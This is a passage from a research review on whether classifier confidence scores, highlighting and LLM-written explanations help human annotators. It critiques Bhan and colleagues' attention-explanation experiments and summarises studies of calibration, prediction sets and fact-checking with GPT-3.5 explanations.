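| | Correct | 80.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| 3 (genre) | Mean time | 10.85 s | 11.25 s | 11.66 s | 12.28 s |
| | Correct | 85.9% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

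People answered 6% faster with CLS-A than with random colours in experiment 1 and 12% faster in experiment 3, and both differences were statistically significant. In experiment 2, they answered 4% slower with CLS-A. That difference was not significant, but the researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect only speedups. After adjustment for text length and other variables, CLS-A was associated with slightly faster answers in experiment 2, so the slowdown may be due to chance.

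Bhan and colleagues write that CLS-A significantly improved both speed and accuracy, but they describe significance tests only for response times. CLS-A's accuracy gains over random colours were 0.9, 1.0 and 2.9 percentage points. The SHAP result in experiment 3 looks more like a speed–accuracy trade-off, because people answered 0.62 seconds faster than with random colours but their accuracy was three percentage points lower.

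All of these gains are measured against random colours, because no one labelled plain text. Random colours may distract annotators. In Schmidt and Biessmann's check with book descriptions, highlighting random words gave slightly worse results than highlighting nothing. Some of CLS-A's advantage could therefore come from being less distracting, and the experiments can't show whether colouring is better than plain text.

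The paper is also inconsistent about its design. It first gives the number of participants in the three experiments as 50, 25 and 25, for a total of 100, and later as 100, 50 and 50. The methods section describes experiment 2 as horror against comedy and experiment 3 as action against drama, but part of the results section reverses them. Ekimetrics (2023), the company where most of the researchers worked, lists action and drama second in a summary with the same title, which supports the order in the results section.

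The instructions and text lengths also differed. Annotators in the genre tasks were told that the colours might help and that they should balance speed against accuracy, while those in the sentiment task were told nothing about the colours and had no reason to hurry. The texts were 32 to 50 words long for sentiment and 19 to 145 for genre. Differences in time between the experiments are therefore weak evidence about the tasks themselves.

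### Probability and speed

Bhan and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression to each participant's response times to find out what made answers faster. The variables included the classifier's probability for the correct label, the length of the text, the colouring method, the number of texts already labelled and the position of the most important words. They then tested whether each variable's average coefficient across participants differed from zero. Fitting each person separately is sensible because a habitually slow annotator cannot distort the result for everyone else.

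Longer texts took longer in all three experiments, as one would expect. For probability, the paper's text states that the average coefficient was negative throughout, meaning that people answered faster when the probability was higher, and that this was significant in experiments 1 and 2. The appendix gives different results:

| Average coefficient | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
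| Probability | −0.224 | +0.005 | +0.032 |
| Text length | +0.044 | +0.115 | +0.083 |

The units are evidently not seconds, but only the signs matter here. An average above zero cannot be significantly below zero, so the text and the appendix cannot both be right about experiment 2. Only the result for experiment 1 is consistent across the paper.

This weakens the finding more than it may seem to. In the sentiment task, nearly all the probabilities were extreme, which leaves little variation to relate to response times. The probabilities were most evenly spread in the action and drama task, so a link should have been easiest to detect there. That task was either experiment 2 or experiment 3, and the appendix gives a positive coefficient for both.

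### From faster answers to better explanations

Suppose the link in experiment 1 is real. It still does not follow that the explanations were better for high-probability texts. That would require the benefit of CLS-A over random colours to grow with the probability, which statisticians call an interaction:

time = b₀ + b₁ · p + b₂ · M + b₃ · p · M

Here p is the probability, and M is 1 for CLS-A and 0 for random colours. The coefficient b₁ measures how much faster people are on high-probability texts when the colours are random. The effect of CLS-A is b₂ + b₃ · p, so its benefit grows with the probability only if b₃ is negative. The paper's regressions included p and M but not their product.

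Two invented sets of response times show why the missing term matters.

| | Probability 0.60, random | Probability 0.60, CLS-A | Probability 0.95, random | Probability 0.95, CLS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same benefit everywhere | 12.0 s | 11.4 s | 10.0 s | 9.4 s |
| Benefit grows with probability | 11.8 s | 11.6 s | 10.2 s | 9.2 s |

In both rows, people are on average 2 seconds faster at the higher probability and 0.6 seconds faster with CLS-A, so a regression without b₃ gives the same coefficients for both. But in the first row the explanations save 0.6 seconds at either probability, while in the second they save 0.2 seconds at the lower probability and 1 second at the higher.

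Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data. If the texts in each condition are divided equally between high and low probability, the difference between the two benefits has twice the standard error of the overall benefit, so measuring it as precisely would take four times as many answers.

### The accuracy curves

The paper's other evidence for its conclusion comes from accuracy. Bhan and colleagues used explainable boosting machines, which predict whether an answer will be correct by adding up a separate curve for each variable, with extra terms for pairs of variables:

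g(probability of a correct answer) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The function g puts the probability on a scale where contributions can be added. Each curve f is built from many small decision trees, so it can bend, unlike the straight line of a linear regression. The researchers fitted one model per colouring method in each experiment. If the curve rose more steeply with the classifier's probability under CLS-A than under random colours, that would suggest the interaction that the time regressions left out.

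The curves only partly support the conclusion. In experiment 2, CLS-A did better than random colours at high probabilities, which fits the conclusion. In experiment 3, it also did better at high probabilities, but did worse at the very highest. In experiment 1, it did better at relatively low probabilities and lost its advantage at high ones, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion. Bhan and colleagues suggest that texts with very high probabilities may be easy to classify. That is plausible, but it would mean that the probability partly measures how easy a text is.

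The curves also rest on little data. Because most answers were right, the researchers sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With 50 participants in experiment 1, each method would have coloured about 1,250 texts, and at 96.1% accuracy annotators would have made about 49 errors with CLS-A. The model for CLS-A would then rest on fewer than 100 answers, or fewer than 200 if there were 100 participants. The researchers repeated the sampling 50 times, but this changes only which correct answers are included and keeps reusing the same few errors. The models for experiment 1 also classified 95% to 99% of answers correctly, which is suspiciously good for predicting individual errors from variables such as response time and text length. This suggests that the curves partly fit noise.

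The conclusion still became stronger in the published version of *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*, whose abstract states that the quality of the explanation "depends strongly on the certainty of the classifier's prediction".

The conclusion is also limited because Bhan and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so words that supported the prediction also supported the right answer. An annotator who followed the colours without reading the rest would have looked fast and accurate. The study therefore could not detect over-reliance or test the most worrying case for annotation, in which the classifier is very certain but wrong.

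### The same link without any explanation

If shared difficulty explains the link, the link should also appear when people work without help from a model. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) provide such a test in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. In a later version of the paper, they gave the same logic problems to five language models and to people recruited online in 2023, who saw no model output. They measured each model's confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of its top two answers.

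One task was to complete simple inferences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", and another was to judge whether syllogisms were valid. In both, the models were more confident on problems that people answered faster, even after the researchers controlled for whether the answers were right and whether the content agreed with common knowledge. The link was clear for the simple inferences, where model confidence was about 0.37 standard deviations lower on problems that took people twice as long. For syllogisms, it only just reached statistical significance.

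The Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, showed no such link. Most people do badly at it, and those who took longer were more likely to be right. Response time probably reflected people's effort more than the problem's difficulty.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) reports this link in actual annotation work. Three expert annotators each made the same 2,100 judgements about whether a student had shown understanding of a mathematical idea in a conversation with a chatbot. Three small language models made the same judgements separately, then gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The annotators' response times had a median of 4.1 seconds and a maximum of more than 24 hours, so Burleigh capped the longest times, adjusted for each annotator's usual speed and took the median across the three annotators.

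| Model | How well confidence separated right from wrong judgements | Correlation of confidence with annotators' time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | −0.18 |

The middle column is the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgement has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Of the models' confidence scores, Claude Haiku's best indicated the model's own errors and also best predicted how long people would take. Even so, they accounted for only about 18% of the variation in the ranking of response times. Gemini used only three different confidence values, which left little variation to correlate with response times.

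Burleigh warns that conversation length could explain the link, since a long conversation takes longer to read and may also contain more conflicting signals that lower a model's confidence. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), length correlated with people's response times at 0.67, and the researchers removed its effect before comparing people with models. Bhan and colleagues also controlled for length, but two 50-word film descriptions can still differ greatly in how obvious the genre is.

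A more direct approach is to set the difficulty in advance. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Pairs were easier when one post contained a much more offensive term than the other, and harder when both contained the same slur, because people had to weigh details such as the topic and the replies. People took 31% longer on pairs with the same slur. On these pairs, six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, produced between 51% and 306% more text. The easier and harder pairs were similar in length, so the difficulty slowed the people and lengthened the models' reasoning.

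Davidson also shows that the link looks much stronger when decisions are averaged. For single decisions, the correlation between people's time and the length of the models' reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when decisions were grouped by the kinds of offensive language in the two posts, because grouping averaged out differences between people and lapses of attention. A model's uncertainty may therefore predict which kinds of item will be slow to label, but be a poor guide to how long one annotator will spend on one item.

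In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained an image-classification network that could use up to five processing steps but was penalized for relying on later ones. They compared the number of steps it used with the time people had taken to label the same small photographs. The correlation was 0.30, and 0.26 after they controlled for image difficulty. Both people and the network were fastest on cars and slowest on deer, but people were quick on horses, while the network was slow. The network was not trained on human response times. Because processing steps are not probabilities, this is only indirect evidence about a classifier's score.

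A much larger figure comes from Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Statistical models based on the uncertainty of its answers accounted for 87% of the variance in human response times, compared with 75% for the general-purpose model Llama. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that this is unsurprising because people take longer when a choice is more uncertain, so a model that has learned how often people choose each option will also predict their response times. The percentages are also conditional R² values, which include variation assigned to random effects, such as differences between participants, so they do not measure the effect of uncertainty alone.

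### Where people and models differ

Models and people tend to find the same items difficult, but not always, and the strength of this tendency depends on how uncertainty is measured. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defined a problem's difficulty as the share of a group of models that got it wrong. Difficulty had a correlation of about 0.51 with uncertainty about the meaning of the final answer, but about 0.25 with average uncertainty about each piece of text. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 indicators across 29 models and found that difficulty for models need not match difficulty for people.

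People and models may also handle difficulty differently. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), reasoning models wrote more on visual puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But people and models differed in whether their longer attempts tended to succeed.

The link between classifier certainty and annotator speed thus appears in several settings, even without explanations, but it is usually modest. The result in experiment 1 is therefore more likely to reflect items that are easy or hard for both the classifier and the annotators, though better explanations may also contribute.

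Some evidence from a different kind of explanation suggests that more certain models explain themselves better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether language models' written explanations helped other models predict their behaviour. The explanations helped at every level of stated confidence, and those from the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 families helped more at high confidence than at medium confidence. Smaller open-weight models showed no consistent trend. The test concerned faithfulness and involved no annotators, so it does not show that the explanations would speed up labelling.

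### Separating difficulty from explanation quality

A better experiment would keep the text the same and change only the certainty of the classifier that supplies the colours. Researchers could train two DistilBERT classifiers on different data and choose film reviews that both label correctly but with different probabilities, say 0.65 and 0.95. Each review would have four versions: plain text, random colours, CLS-A colours from the less certain classifier and CLS-A colours from the more certain one. Each annotator would see a review only once, in a randomly chosen version.

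The time annotators take on plain text would show how hard each review is for people. The main comparison would be between the two CLS-A versions of the same review, which differ only in their colours. If annotators are faster and at least as accurate with colours from the more certain classifier, its explanations are more useful. If there is no difference, the link between certainty and speed in ordinary annotation probably comes from the reviews themselves. Each classifier should be the more certain one on some of the reviews, because otherwise the effect of certainty couldn't be separated from other differences between the classifiers.

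Temperature scaling a single classifier would not work, because it changes the probability but not the attention weights, so annotators who cannot see the probability would see an identical screen. The amount of colour also needs to be equal across conditions, especially if the experiment includes SHAP, because its scores can add up to a larger total when the prediction is more certain. The darker colours might then speed people up even if the choice of words is no better.

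The same design could include reviews that one classifier labels correctly and the other gets wrong. If annotators repeat the error only when they see the second classifier's colours, the explanation has misled them, since the review is the same in both versions. Comparing errors made at 0.65 with errors made at 0.95 would show whether a classifier's explanations are more misleading when it is more certain.

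## Showing people the model's probability score

Bhan and colleagues hid the classifier's probability from their annotators, but an annotation tool can display it. If the score is calibrated, an annotator could accept a label at 95% and look more closely at one at 55%. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people did use a displayed score in this way, but their answers did not improve.

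### Correct N times out of 10

The 72 participants, all workers on Mechanical Turk, guessed whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw a table of eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. The table also showed how many out of ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000, which gave participants some of the knowledge an expert would have. Participants gained five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

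After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 40 more. In each, they gave their own answer, saw information from the AI, and then chose between their answer and the AI's. The experiment varied three things, which makes eight conditions with nine participants each:

- Half the participants saw the AI's probability score and half did not.
- Half saw the AI's answer, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing it.
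- For half, the AI used all eight facts. For the others it lacked marital status, and the researchers told them so.

The researchers showed the score as a frequency, telling participants that the prediction was "correct N times out of 10" for similar people. They had checked that the model was well calibrated. To include enough doubtful cases, they divided the possible scores, from 50% to 100%, into five ten-point bands and drew eight cases from each band for every participant. A calibrated model should be right on about 75% of such a sample, the average of the five bands, and this model was. Participants were right on 65% of the cases before they saw anything from the AI.

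The study measured reliance in two ways. Switching was the share of disagreements in which participants took the AI's answer. When participants could not see the AI's answer, switching was instead the share of all cases they handed over to the AI. Agreement was the share of all cases in which the final answer matched the AI's. It is a looser measure because it includes cases where the participant's first answer already matched the AI's.

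Participants who saw scores switched more often, mainly when the score was above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the display made little difference, though people seemed to switch slightly less often below 60%. Participants who didn't see scores switched about equally often in every band. The effect of the display therefore depended on the band, with F(4,256) = 15.8. If the effect were the same in every band, F would be around 1, and a value this high would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Agreement showed the same pattern more weakly, with F(4,256) = 3.82.

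A high score was enough to make participants let the AI decide a case without seeing its answer, and the effect was similar when they could see it. Knowing that the AI had no data on marital status did not make them more reluctant to rely on it. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who saw scores and those who did not.

### Nothing better to replace a doubtful answer

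Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the fact that cases with low scores were also hard for people. People were less accurate than the AI in every band, although the gap was smaller in the low ones, so participants who distrusted a doubtful answer had no better one to replace it with. In the high bands, where showing the score did change behaviour, people and the AI seldom disagreed anyway.

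When there are only two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. This gives a simple equation:

AI's accuracy − person's accuracy = share of cases only the AI gets right − share only the person gets right

If the AI is more accurate than the person within a band, the person gains by taking its answer whenever they disagree in that band. In this experiment the AI was more accurate in all five bands, so a participant who had only the score to go on would have done best by always switching to the AI's answer, even at 55%. Participants switched less often when the score was below 60%, which probably made them less accurate. To beat the AI, they would have had to recognise the cases in which they were right and it was wrong.

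The more the errors of people and the AI overlap, the fewer cases there are where one is right and the other wrong. People were wrong on 35% of cases and the AI on 25%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 9% of cases, and someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would reach 91% accuracy. If people also got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, the limit would be 75%, the AI's own accuracy. The researchers compared accuracy within bands rather than errors on individual cases, so their evidence of overlap is indirect.

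The experiment could also have missed a small improvement. Suppose the display raised switching by 30 percentage points in the two bands above 80%, and people were 15 points less accurate than the AI in those bands. Accuracy would rise by 4.5 points there, but by only 1.8 points over all 40 cases. With 36 participants in each group, chance variation in the answers alone gives the comparison a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the experiment would usually miss a 1.8-point gain.

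### A bar chart instead of a score

In a second experiment, nine new participants did the same task with the AI's answer and a SHAP chart. Orange bars showed facts that made a high income more likely, and blue bars showed facts that made it less likely. In principle, people could get the score from the chart by adding up the bars, with a sum near zero meaning that the prediction was doubtful. The researchers suspect that people without training only checked whether the longest bars made sense. That check would not reveal the model's certainty, because marital status, for example, could be the main reason for a prediction whether the model was certain or not.

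They compared these participants with 18 from the first experiment, nine who had seen the AI's answer and score and nine who had seen only the answer. With the chart, switching stayed about the same in every band and did not differ significantly from switching with the answer alone (p = 0.66). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

This is very weak evidence that explanations have no effect. With nine people in each of two groups, a difference must be about 1.4 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group. The nine also joined separately, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the chart or the score. The results do suggest that the score affected switching more than this chart did (p < 0.001).

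Neither experiment supports any conclusion about speed, because the researchers disabled the submit button for the first ten seconds of every case to make people pay attention. Someone who accepted a 95% score at once had to wait as long as someone who spent the ten seconds reading the table.

### When only the model is sure

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, used the same census data but chose cases to separate what was hard for people from what was hard for the model. The cases were split equally among those easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people and easy only for the model. Participants guessed whether a person earned more than $100,000, a threshold adjusted for inflation, and could revise their answer after seeing the model's. The number of participants is 112 in the methods section but 120 in the abstract.

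One group saw only the model's answer, and a second also saw its probability. A third saw both of these and how often the model correctly identified people in each income class. The fourth saw all of this plus SHAP charts for the individual case and for the model in general.

Advice helped mainly when participants were unsure and the model was sure, with statistically significant gains in three of the four groups. When participants were sure and the model was not, accuracy hardly changed. When both were sure, accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was statistically significant only in the group with charts. People and models tend to find the same cases hard, so cases that only the model finds easy are probably less common in ordinary data than in this experiment, and the average benefit there would be smaller.

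Papantonis and Belle conclude that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy, while explanations improved understanding. The evidence for understanding is better, because participants who had seen the charts did better on questions about which facts influenced the model's answer and which changes would reverse it. The conclusion about accuracy is based on every group significantly exceeding the model's 75% accuracy except the group shown only the model's answer. But two of those groups had started with higher accuracy, and the group shown only the answer improved most over its own first answers, so the gains cannot be credited to the displayed probability.

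Confidence also stands out in Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, a reanalysis of two experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications. Everyone saw the AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation. On the 1,066 decisions where the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83. Explaining the individual case by its features, instead of giving rules or a summary of the model's behaviour, multiplied them by 1.46. The fitted model implies these accuracies:

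| | Low AI confidence | High AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or summary of the model | 49% | 73% |
| Explanation of the individual case | 59% | 81% |

AI confidence was the strongest predictor, but that does not show that displaying it had an effect. Everyone saw the scores, so the analysis cannot rule out that the high-confidence applications were easier. It also covers only cases where the AI was right, so it does not show whether high scores made people accept wrong answers too.

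The researchers calculated the loan scores from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the two answers, so these scores were not probabilities either. Scores below 44.3 counted as low. If the score was one minus the entropy in bits, a prediction with a probability of 87% would score about 44. Participants who read this as a 44% chance of being right would have distrusted an answer that was fairly likely to be right.

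### Checking labels with the score in view

*A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021) uses a task closer to annotation. On Mechanical Turk, 200 workers read film plots that a classifier had labelled with two or three genres, and decided whether all the genres were right. Each worker judged ten plots with no aid, ten with a probability for each genre, ten with the option to highlight the sentences that had influenced the classifier, and ten with both aids. Half of the plots had at least one wrong genre, but workers did not know the proportion.

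| Display | Correct decisions | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Mean time per film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 57.7% | 19% | 66% | 43.4 s |
| Probabilities | 57.7% | 18% | 67% | 45.5 s |
| Highlighted sentences | 60.4% | 20% | 59% | 45.2 s |
| Both | 62.2% | 17% | 59% | 45.0 s |

The over-reliance figures follow from the published rates of agreement. Workers accepted 59% of the films that had a wrong genre. Qu and colleagues write that even in the best case people accepted about 40% of false positives, but 40% is the share of accepted films that had a wrong genre.

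Showing probabilities alone made no difference to accuracy. Accuracy was significantly higher when workers saw both probabilities and highlighting than when they saw only probabilities, and most of the improvement seems to come from the highlighting. For example, the classifier labelled one film as crime, probably because of the word "agent" in a sentence about an insurance agent. The mistake is easy to see when that sentence is highlighted as the most influential. The probabilities did affect how workers used the highlighting, as workers concentrated more on particular genres when scores were visible.

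Part of the problem may be that workers saw a probability for each genre but had to judge the whole set. If three genres each have a probability of 80% and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 51%, so three high scores can give workers false reassurance about the set.

Showing the score had no significant effect on how long workers took. But the researchers had replaced the data of 20 workers whose median time was 12 seconds or less per film. This is a reasonable way to exclude careless work, but it could also remove people who accepted high-scoring labels without reading the plot, which is how showing a score is most likely to save time.

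In a later laboratory study, showing people a probability and highlighting slowed them down. *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023) describes a study in which 30 people with graduate-level training checked the topics that a classifier had assigned to medical abstracts. Each person judged 12 abstracts with both aids and 12 with neither. They took an average of 120 seconds per abstract with the aids and 105 without, a significant difference. Accuracy was 63% with the aids and 60% without, a difference of about 11 of the 360 decisions made with each display, which was not significant. Self-reported confidence rose much more, from 3.7 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale.

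Interviews suggest why the aids took extra time. Some participants decided first and then checked their answer against the score or the highlighting, and others read more closely when the score was low. Some also skimmed abstracts with high scores, so the display may have saved time on some abstracts and added time on others, a difference that an average over all abstracts doesn't show.

Several participants had trouble interpreting the number. Some read 50% as "somewhat confident", although it means the classifier gave the topic even odds of applying. Two rejected correct topics because the scores were close to 60%. The scores were also too high on average in this experiment, because every suggested topic had a probability above 50% but the researchers had chosen the abstracts so that exactly half of the topics were right.

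### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the AI's confidence scores. Participants identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's suggestion with a percentage score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70% of photographs in every group, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone were right on about 65%.

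The first experiment had 126 participants, divided equally between the three groups. After ten practice photographs without feedback, they judged 30 more. In the second experiment, another 126 people did the same, but the researchers told them beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during practice.

| Average score | Switched to the AI's answer | Switched to a wrong AI answer | Did not switch to a right AI answer | Accuracy gain, in points |
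|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60%, told | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70%, told | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80%, told | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

The figures for not switching to a right answer seem to include photographs on which the participant already agreed with the AI, so they overstate under-reliance. The differences between groups are still informative.

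Without a warning, scores that were too high increased over-reliance and scores that were too low increased under-reliance. In either case, participants lost about five points of the possible accuracy gain. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI described its calibration correctly.

With the warning and feedback, about three quarters did so, but accuracy did not improve significantly. People who knew the AI was overconfident switched to fewer of its wrong answers, but also to fewer of its right ones. They rated its predictions as less trustworthy, although the predictions were as accurate as before. A warning is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the scores before people see them.

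The 70% scores were calibrated only on average. Each could be up to 15 points above or below the group's average, and right answers did not necessarily have higher scores than wrong ones. The results suggest that this mattered, because raising every score by ten points should have made people switch more often to both right and wrong answers, but only switches to wrong answers increased. Li and colleagues do not report response times, so it is unknown whether the inflated scores also made people answer sooner.

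### Several possible labels instead of one

A prediction set expresses uncertainty by listing several labels. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that a chosen share of them, such as 95%, include the right label. It uses labeled images that were not in the classifier's training data. For each image, it adds up the classifier's probabilities from the most likely label down to the right one. It then finds the total that is high enough to include the right label for 95% of these images. For a new image, it lists labels from the most likely down until their probabilities reach that total. If the total is 0.96, an image with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.07 for its top labels gets a set of three, while an image with 0.98 for its top label gets a set of one.

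*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of conformal prediction that keeps sets short by penalising unlikely labels. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 images by choosing from 1,000 labels, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Depending on their group, they saw no predictions, the top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a prediction set without probabilities. Twelve of the 16 images had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made the classifier much less accurate.

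| Images | No predictions | Top label | Top ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard and corrupted, about 30 labels in the set | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard and corrupted, about 91 labels in the set | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

For the images in the second row, the classifier's top label was always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no predictions. Showing a prediction set nearly doubled accuracy on those images compared with showing no predictions. On the images with the longest sets, prediction sets gave no advantage over no predictions, while the other two displays reduced accuracy.

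Sets were less useful when the classifier was reliable. On easy corrupted images, all three displays always included the right label, but people's accuracy was 90% with the top label, 86% with ten labels and 80% with a set. The longer lists gave people more wrong labels to choose from. The sets also lacked the probabilities shown with the other two displays, so length may not be the only cause.

The 95% target applies only to images like those used to build the sets. The sets contained the right label for 90% of the hard corrupted images in the experiment, but the researchers report coverage of around 80% in other selections of corrupted images. People often failed to find the right label even when the set contained it. Earlier work by Straitouri and Rodriguez, cited by Zhang and colleagues (2024), suggests that restricting people to the labels in the set can make them more accurate if the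 model is well calibrated. The restriction would also prevent them from correcting a set that leaves out the right label.

Participants took about 20 minutes to complete the session, and slightly longer when shown ten labels or a prediction set than when shown one label or none. Longer lists therefore seem to take more time to read, but session totals do not show how the extra time was split between easy and hard images.

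## Explanations of wrong answers, and the cost of checking them

A low probability score gives an annotator a reason to doubt the label but no new information to judge it by. A written explanation supplies reasons, but a language model can write them just as fluently for a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how well people judged factual claims with such explanations, and compared the claims the model got right with those it got wrong.

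### Fact-checking with and without the sources

The 80 participants, recruited online, each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other players. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

There were five groups of 16, each with different help:

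- the claim alone
- ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program
- a short explanation that GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, had written from the same paragraphs
- two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false
- both the paragraphs and the single explanation

The verdict in the single explanation was right for 78% of the 200 claims in the test set. The table splits the claims by whether that verdict was right, including for the groups that never saw the explanation.

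| What participants saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was 73% with the paragraphs, 74% with the explanation and 59% with the claim alone. People took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the paragraphs. On these averages alone, the explanation would be the better choice.

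With two possible answers, an accuracy of 35% means that participants accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts. People who saw only the claim gave the same wrong answer 51% of the time, so about 14 percentage points of this over-reliance came from the explanation. The rest came from claims that were hard for everyone.

If these rates stayed the same, participants would be more accurate overall with the explanation than with the paragraphs whenever the explanation was right on more than about 70% of claims. A better model would so make explanations look better on average, but readers would still miss most of its remaining errors. Participants also rejected 13% of the right verdicts. At the same rates, they would be 84% accurate with a model that was right 95% of the time, compared with 95% if they accepted every verdict.

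Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. When they rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York false, but its explanation gave those same places for his death and burial. An error with a consistent explanation was much harder to notice without the sources.

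The opposing explanations reduced over-reliance, but they also made people less accurate on the claims that the single explanation got right. Participants often chose the more convincing side, and GPT-3.5 sometimes invented facts to support the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The explanation against it correctly ranked him fifth, but the one in favour repeated that he was third. Based on the figures in the table, two opposing explanations would beat a single one only if the single one were right less than 60% of the time.

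Response time was a poor guide to accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.099 across all groups. Si and colleagues describe the correlations within groups as weak too, but for participants who saw only the explanation it was −0.539, meaning slower answers tended to be less accurate. These participants had no sources to consult, which may be why extra time didn't help. In general, harder claims probably take longer and more careful reading improves accuracy, and these effects can cancel out.

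Self-reported confidence was not much better. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who had received help reported an average confidence above 0.6 for wrong judgements as well as right ones. Those who had read the paragraphs were more confident than those who had seen only explanations, even when they were wrong.

### Right answers are accepted faster

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found a clearer link between speed and the AI's accuracy. Their 136 participants each read eight short texts with a question and an answer attributed to an AI, and judged whether each answer was right. Participants did not know that half of the answers were wrong.

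Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers (95%) but rejected only 283 of the 544 wrong ones (52%). They were also significantly faster when the answer was right. Right answers may be easier to confirm, since a reader who finds the answer in the text can stop there. But some of the extra time on wrong answers was probably typing, because the form asked anyone who rejected an answer to type the correct one, and participants rejected wrong answers much more often.

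Nine groups saw different explanations or none. Some saw highlighted words, chosen by people or by a program, and others saw a written explanation or a sentence taken from the text. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. It ranged from 72% to 81% in the groups with highlighting, compared with 79% for people who saw the same answers without it. With written explanations from ChatGPT, accuracy was 68%, compared with 73% without. Each group made only about 120 judgements, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points.

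Participants scored highest, at 81%, with highlights from integrated gradients, a method that weights words by how the model's output changes as they are gradually introduced into the input. They rated these highlights as significantly less helpful than highlights made by people, and took longer with them. Pafla and colleagues suggest that unconvincing highlights made people read more carefully. The slower responses fit that explanation, but participants made only two more correct judgements out of 120 than with no highlighting.

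Participants who trusted the AI more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.38). Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so distrust was a good strategy in this experiment. The correlation might disappear or reverse with an AI that was right 95% of the time.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

An explanation that merely makes people accept more advice will raise their accuracy if the AI is better at the task than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was better than people in earlier experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. They therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and compared explanations with a display of the AI's answer and confidence.

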